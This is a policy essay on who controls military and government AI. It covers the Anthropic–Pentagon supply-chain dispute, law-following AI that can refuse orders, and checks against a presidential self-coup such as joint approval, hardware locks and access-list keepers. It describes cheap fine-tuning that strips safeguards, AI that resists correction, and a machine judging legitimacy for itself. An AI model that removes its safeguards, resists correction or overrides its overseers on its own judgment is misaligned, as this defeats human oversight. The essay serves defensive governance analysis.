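The US government has clashed with a developer over who decides what a military AI will refuse to do. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, relaxing its usual terms for national security work but keeping its bans on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply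 Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that on 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The department then ordered its removal within 180 days.

The Pentagon says a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. It also feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not work when needed. Anthropic objected to the two uses themselves, and has argued in court that the government did not give it the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required.

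The courts have so far split because the Pentagon relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found one designation unlawful because the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would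 probably agree.

Anthropic wanted to forbid some uses that the Pentagon considers lawful, so their dispute was not about law-following AI. A law-following machine would in theory satisfy a contract for "any lawful use". But the two sides would still have to agree on who decides what is lawful, and a defence secretary who expected the machine to reject his lawyers' opinions might call it a supply chain risk too. If the appeals court's ruling stands, it could help a future government replace a supplier whose machine might refuse its orders.

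### Whether a machine's veto is an unelected power

The main objection to law-following AI is that an unelected machine that can refuse an elected president's orders has power over the government. An article in Lawfare raises a similar question about where a company gets the authority to write Claude's constitution.

Supporters can reply that the machine would enforce laws passed by an elected legislature, and that it could only refuse orders, as a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd without governing the country. It would not choose the country's goals or give orders of its own. A president who disliked a refusal could ask a court to overrule it, ask the legislature to change the law, or have people do the job instead.

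This reply is good but incomplete. A soldier's mistake affects how one rifle is used, while a superintelligence might misread a statute in every agency at once, and by then there might be too few trained people left to take over. Someone must also choose between competing readings of the law, and a machine that does so thousands of times a day will shape the law, even unintentionally. The objection applies more strongly to a machine that judges legitimacy for itself, as Claude is supposed to, than to one that accepts a court's answer.

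The strength of the case for a veto therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the machine wrongly refuses to move the ballots, a judge can correct it on Sunday, but nobody may be able to repair the election if it wrongly agrees. During a missile attack, however, a wrongful refusal could kill millions of people, so defensive actions that lawyers have reviewed in advance should not have to wait for a new legal analysis.

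### Who could retrain the machine

A model's rule against following illegal orders protects nobody if the president can have it removed. Engineers train such rules into a model and can remove them with more training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Removing a rule from a much more capable model might be harder, but whoever held a complete copy could keep trying in private.

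Retraining could give a president all four powers of command, because the machine follows its access list only while its software and training make it do so. Today the developers control retraining. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that Anthropic has not specified who must approve changes to that constitution. If the state owned the superintelligence, its engineers would probably work for the executive branch, and a president could replace those who refused to retrain it. A president might not need to retrain it if a copy made before the law-following training was still in storage.

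Engineers could build the machine to resist retraining, but then they might be unable to correct a dangerous mistake it had learned. O'Keefe and colleagues list resistance to correction as a danger of badly designed AI. It seems better to make changes difficult than impossible. They suggest computer chips that would run only AI certified as law-following. An inspector outside the executive branch could also keep a digital fingerprint of the approved model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and compare it each day with the fingerprint of the model in use.

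A fingerprint would reveal a secret change but could not prevent one, and the altered machine might move the ballots before the inspector noticed. Prevention would require hardware that rejected any new version until several independent offices had approved it. That hardware would need a list of the offices whose approval counted, and a president who controlled the list could still remove the rule.

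## Dividing command among several offices

A president would find it much harder to remove a rule that the AI must follow the law if the hardware also required approval from people the president did not control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could block a large training run until several countries had approved it. Similar locks could protect the access list, or stop the AI from acting against people within the country without a second office's consent. The head of government would still give ordinary orders, but would share the few powers needed for a self-coup with other offices.

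Three questions help in judging any such arrangement. Can the commander remove it alone? Does it still work if the commander appoints the other people whose consent it requires? How much delay does it add?

### Joint approval of dangerous orders

Davidson and his co-authors suggest two ways to stop one person from commanding too many autonomous weapons. An army could put each junior officer in charge of a few machines, so that a general could move a large force only through human subordinates. Or it could let large groups of machines act together but require several people to approve their orders. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful ones. They do not choose between the two options. Keeping the junior officers gives many people the chance to refuse an order, but it sacrifices some of the machines' speed.

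The most detailed proposals for joint approval concern nuclear weapons. Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, argue that requiring certificates from the defence secretary and the attorney general would strengthen a president's command as well as limit it. Officers would have less reason to doubt a first-strike order that came with both certificates, and firm legal grounds to refuse one that did not. *Unchecked and Unbalanced* (2019) also argues for approval within the executive branch over a larger role for Congress, partly because officers would then not have to judge the order's legality themselves.

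But a president could dismiss either official and keep dismissing replacements until one agreed. Gronlund, Wright and Fetter (2018), in *How to limit presidential authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, would therefore require consent from the next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House, whom the president cannot dismiss. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already tracks every successor's location, so the Pentagon could reach both quickly. If it could not reach both, the decision would revert to the president and one other person, or to the president alone.

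That fallback makes sense against a surprise missile attack, but it would be dangerous with a superintelligence. A president who wanted to act alone could order the machine to cut off the Speaker's phone. A safer rule would unlock only defensive actions that lawyers had already reviewed if contact with the key-holders were lost.

### Three of five officials

Suppose a statute requires three of five officials to approve any use of the superintelligence against people at home. Also suppose each official independently has a 20% chance of approving an illegal order and a 90% chance of approving a lawful one. An illegal order would pass about 6% of the time, and a lawful one about 99%.

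The president then replaces members with loyal appointees who will approve anything. An illegal order passes 18% of the time with one loyal appointee and 49% of the time with two. With three it always passes, so the president in effect has sole authority, even if the panel still meets and keeps minutes.

Raising the number of required approvals helps, up to a point.

| Approvals needed | Illegal order, five independent officials | Illegal order, three loyal appointees | Lawful order, five independent officials |
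|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 6% | 100% | 99% |
| Four of five | 1% | 36% | 92% |
| All five | Under 0.1% | 4% | 59% |

On these invented figures, requiring four of the five officials to agree looks like the best compromise, because requiring unanimity would block two in five lawful orders. But a fourth loyal appointee would make the four-vote rule useless too, so who chooses the officials matters more than how many must agree.

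The officials' decisions would also be less independent than the calculation assumes. If all five read a briefing that the president's superintelligence wrote, one convincing forgery could persuade all of them. They would need their own analysts and probably their own AI.

### What Trump v. Slaughter implies

Because *Slaughter* lets a president dismiss the heads of a regulatory agency at will, an approver inside the executive branch has only a weak veto. The veto still has some value, because dismissals take time and attract attention. If each person had a 20% chance of agreeing, the president would have to ask about fifteen people to collect three signatures. A president who could screen candidates for loyalty would need to ask far fewer.

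Congress could make dismissing panel members less useful to a president by treating an empty seat as a refusal. If the panel needed a minimum number of members to act, an option that the Congressional Research Service lists, the Senate could prevent action by declining to confirm new ones. A president who dismissed the whole panel could not get its approval unless the Senate confirmed loyal replacements. But the vacancies would also block lawful orders, and the president would probably argue in court that Congress had obstructed the executive power.

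A lasting American veto may therefore have to sit outside the executive branch, which raises a different constitutional problem. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a board of nine members of Congress that could veto decisions about Washington's airports. By the same reasoning, the Speaker of the House probably could not veto a president's orders to a superintelligence. The vice president is a somewhat better candidate, because the office is elected and the president cannot dismiss its holder. But the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who could object to sharing it, and most vice presidents owe their place on the ticket to that president.

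Judges have the strongest legal basis for sharing command, at least over searches and arrests, because they already issue warrants. Since 1978 a special court has also approved surveillance of suspected foreign agents inside the United States. A warrant requirement doesn't protect any official from dismissal, so *Slaughter* should not affect it. But judicial approval may be a weak check, since the surveillance court usually hears only the government's side and has approved the great majority of requests.

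Warrants are poorly suited to military operations, where the law is also much less certain. *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* (Mulligan, 2017) reports that scholars disagree about which war powers, if any, are beyond Congress's control. Courts have often declined to settle wartime disputes between the two branches. It might therefore be unclear whether a law requiring joint approval binds the commander in chief until a president defies it.

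Other constitutions allow command to be divided further. German law generally requires parliament's consent before the armed forces go into combat abroad. In an emergency the government may act first, but it must then ask for approval and bring the troops home if parliament refuses.

### A separate keeper of the access list

Joint approval protects a country only while the machine has the correct list of people who must approve, so someone the commander does not control must keep that list. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes the closest published design, a board for a government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. An act of Congress would give the board binding authority over training and deploying large models. Reversible decisions would require a simple majority, and potentially irreversible ones a supermajority.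 Appointments could follow those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members need Senate confirmation and include no more than three from one party.

The design is a good starting point, but it has two gaps. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted the board to judge technical safety and excluded the concentration of power from the study, so the access list would be an extra duty. The proposal also came out nine months before *Slaughter*, after which a president could probably dismiss such a board at will.

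Congress might turn to the comptroller general, who heads its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The president nominates the comptroller general for a 15-year term but cannot dismiss them. Because Congress can remove the comptroller general, *Bowsher v. Synar*, which concerned this same office, would probably bar them from approving changes to the list. They could probably still lawfully hold a read-only copy and report every change to Congress.

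Even that role would depend on who held the office, because a long term protects an appointee loyal to the president as well as an independent one. In November 2026, the newsletter of Goldsmith and Bauer (2026) warned that Eric Ueland, a budget official and President Trump's nominee for comptroller general, "could hamstring GAO for fifteen years".

A court could instead appoint the keeper, as the Constitution allows for some lower-ranking officers. *Slaughter* left open whether a president could dismiss such a person directly. Britain has no comparable obstacle, because its chief auditor is an officer of the House of Commons who can be dismissed only by a vote of both Houses. Parliament could give that official the list now, though a prime minister with a firm majority could take it back by statute.

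### Equal access and several suppliers

Legislators and judges could check the commander's claims themselves if they had equally capable AI. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate staffs for the majority and the minority, so that each party would have experts it trusted. The office would have secure computers for examining classified systems. The research agenda by O'Keefe and colleagues raises the possibility of AI that audits the executive's systems without revealing secrets, and suggests that the courts' need for better AI may be especially urgent.

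Shared access need not cover every AI capability. Davidson and colleagues would share strategic advice widely, including with every political party, but would give cyberattack tools first to the people who defend critical systems. They would not share weapons design capabilities widely, but would have several government bodies oversee them.

Shared access does not delay the commander's orders or depend on the commander's appointees. But it cannot stop an order, and it works only if the commander cannot switch it off. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president halt a training run without anyone else's approval, which seems reasonable. But if that power also covered the copy that Congress used, the president could cut off Congress's access and cite safety as the reason. Congress's system should therefore run in a different building, under a contract that Congress controls.

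Using several suppliers is mainly a defence against secret loyalty. Davidson told Filan that one company's AI could control a military robot while another's had the power to shut it down. Two companies that trained their systems separately could also inspect each other's work. This arrangement offers less protection if both companies used a third company's AI to build their systems, because both systems could inherit the same hidden flaw.

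Having a second system does much less to prevent a self-coup. If both systems obey the president, there is no reason to expect the second to stop the first. The arrangement becomes a check only if someone other than the president controls the shutdown, or if at least one supplier's system refuses illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues point out that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. It can, however, stop buying from that supplier, as the Pentagon's break with Anthropic showed.

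### A ban on domestic military use

Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest a hard rule that autonomous weapons may never fire on a country's own citizens. The weapons could operate abroad, and at home only against foreign invaders or hostile AI. Only human soldiers would deal with a domestic insurrection, so a president would still need people willing to fight their fellow citizens.

O'Keefe's proposal covers more than weapons. Congress would ban the executive from using advanced AI for certain purposes, which might include domestic military operations, criminal investigations, prosecutions and domestic intelligence. Before using a particular system for one of these purposes, the president would have to describe the system, its safeguards and its permitted users, and Congress would have to approve the system by ordinary law. The approval could expire on a fixed date, or lapse if officials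 broke its conditions. Officials and suppliers who knowingly broke the ban would face penalties. Testing would need no separate approval.

This approach suits American law after *Slaughter* because it limits what anyone may do with the AI but leaves the president free to dismiss subordinates. One weakness is that the president's own Justice Department would have to enforce the ban. Another is the ban's exceptions. O'Keefe compares the ban to the Posse Comitatus Act, which generally keeps the regular army out of domestic law enforcement. But the Insurrection Act lets a president send in troops after deciding that certain kinds of unrest exist. A ban on domestic AI weapons would offer almost no protection if the president alone could declare that protesters were foreign invaders.

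### When the commander loses office, dies or falls ill

The machine could stop accepting an outgoing US president's orders at noon on inauguration day, when the president's nuclear code also expires. It would be safer still for every commander's credentials to expire after, say, 30 days unless the keeper of the list of authorized commanders renewed them. A president trying to stay in command would then need the list keeper's help, and opponents would not have to revoke the president's access, as they would if credentials were permanent.

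A leader's death is fairly simple to plan for. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that some nuclear states have procedures that automatically pass launch authority to another official if the leader is lost. In the United States, the vice president has a separate briefcase of launch options. When most of the officials in the line of succession gather in one place, one stays elsewhere with another briefcase.

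Incapacity is much harder to handle. When a gunman wounded Ronald Reagan in March 1981, nobody formally transferred his powers during the surgery, and FBI agents took his nuclear code card along with his clothes as evidence. The 25th Amendment lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unable to serve. The president can dispute this, and Congress may then take up to three weeks to decide. Gronlund and colleagues doubt that the procedure could work fast enough to stop an unstable president from ordering a nuclear attack. A president who suspected that a declaration was coming could also dismiss cabinet members before they voted.

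During a dispute over who holds command, the machine could accept only defensive orders that lawyers had reviewed in advance, whichever claimant gave them. It should also refuse any change to its access list until the dispute ended. Plotters might also falsely report a healthy president as incapacitated and take command themselves, so at least two independent offices should have to confirm such a report, and the president should have a chance to answer it.

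### How the arrangements compare

The answers below assume that the commander can neither retrain the machine nor tamper with its hardware alone.

| Arrangement | Can the commander remove it alone? | Does it work if the commander appoints the key-holders? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by cabinet members | In effect, by dismissing them | No | Minutes to hours |
| Approval by a judge | Not lawfully | Partly, because judges keep their posts after appointment | Hours, or less with a judge on call |
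| Separate keeper of the access list | Probably, if the keeper is in the US executive branch | Only with long terms or seats for the opposition | None for ordinary orders, days for changes to the list |
| Equal AI for legislature and courts | No, if it runs on separate hardware | Yes, because they choose their own staff | None |
| Several suppliers | Often, by ending contracts | Only if an outsider controls the shutdown or a machine refuses | Almost none |
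| Ban on domestic military use | Not lawfully | Yes, if the machine enforces it | None abroad, weeks or more for an exception |
| Automatic transfer | No, if credentials expire by themselves | Only if an outsider certifies the successor | None normally, up to weeks in a dispute |

The protections that cause the least delay are equal access, expiring credentials and an outside keeper of the list. Cabinet approval is the form of divided command that fits most easily into the American executive branch, but it is also the easiest for a president to defeat.

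### Advice for a single national project

A government that put all its advanced AI into one project would need most of these protections at once. Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, such as theft by foreign spies. If a government does centralise, they prefer a partnership with companies to nationalisation, and would let several organisations sell access to what the project builds. They would also have legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries oversee the project, with formal rules against using the AI for a politician's or party's gain.

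They also suggest that the legislature might approve the appointment and removal of the project's leaders, and perhaps the project's most dangerous decisions. American law would allow the Senate to confirm the leaders, but requiring its consent to remove them would conflict with the *Myers* ruling of 1926. A parliamentary country could adopt the suggestion much more easily.

Davidson told Filan that a carefully designed central project could be safer than today's situation, where few rules constrain either the companies or a president who demands unrestricted AI from them. He thought several well-regulated projects would be safer still. That seems right for self-coups, because a president would have to win over or coerce more than one organisation.

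Allied governments could hold a veto that no president can dismiss. Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, argues in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* that a coalition of democracies would probably insist on checks because each member would fear losing power to the others. The plan, modelled on the satellite network Intelsat, would give the partners influence over only a few decisions, while the United States ran the project day to day.

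One precedent is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which barred the United States from using the atomic bomb against another country without Britain's consent. Britain consented in July 1945 and gave up its veto in 1948. A partner that depends on American protection may not keep a veto for long.

### Paralysis, leaks and faster rivals

Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, argues against joint approval. Like Hamilton, Whitlark values speed and secrecy, but is mainly concerned with deterrence. If enemies think Congress might fail to authorise a strike in time, they may risk attacking, and allies who lose confidence in American protection may want their own nuclear weapons. Whitlark thinks requiring approval from even two cabinet members would add a dangerous delay, and would prefer that officials consult Congress in peacetime and that Congress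 attach conditions to funding.

This is a strong argument about retaliation and a good reason to exempt defence against an attack in progress, as Betts and Waxman do. It hardly applies to auditing judges or changing the access list, because a president's ability to do either quickly doesn't deter any enemy.

Paralysis is a more serious problem for decisions that need a new law. O'Keefe concedes that a gridlocked Congress could leave the government without useful AI, but argues that automating the executive branch without more oversight would be disastrous. A sensible compromise is to make stopping easier than starting. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run but require increasingly senior approval to prolong the halt, so that a saboteur could cause only a short delay.

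More key-holders mean more leaks, which could warn an enemy about a planned operation. But they would also make a self-coup harder to keep secret, as long as at least one key-holder was willing to speak. The number of people who see an order could therefore depend on its target, with very few for a strike on a foreign submarine and many more for anything aimed at legislators, judges or voters.

A rival state under one ruler would need none of these approvals. That would give it a small advantage in battle, if defensive orders were exempt, but could give it a large one in development, where a board might delay a new model for months. Hastings-Woodhouse expects such pauses to be necessary anyway, because nobody may be able to show that a very advanced model is safe before the project is ready to train it. The rival might gain more by attacking the key-holders than by developing models faster.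 If a panel of five needed four votes to approve an order, killing two members would block every order that required its approval. Each member would therefore need an alternate, chosen in advance by someone other than the commander.
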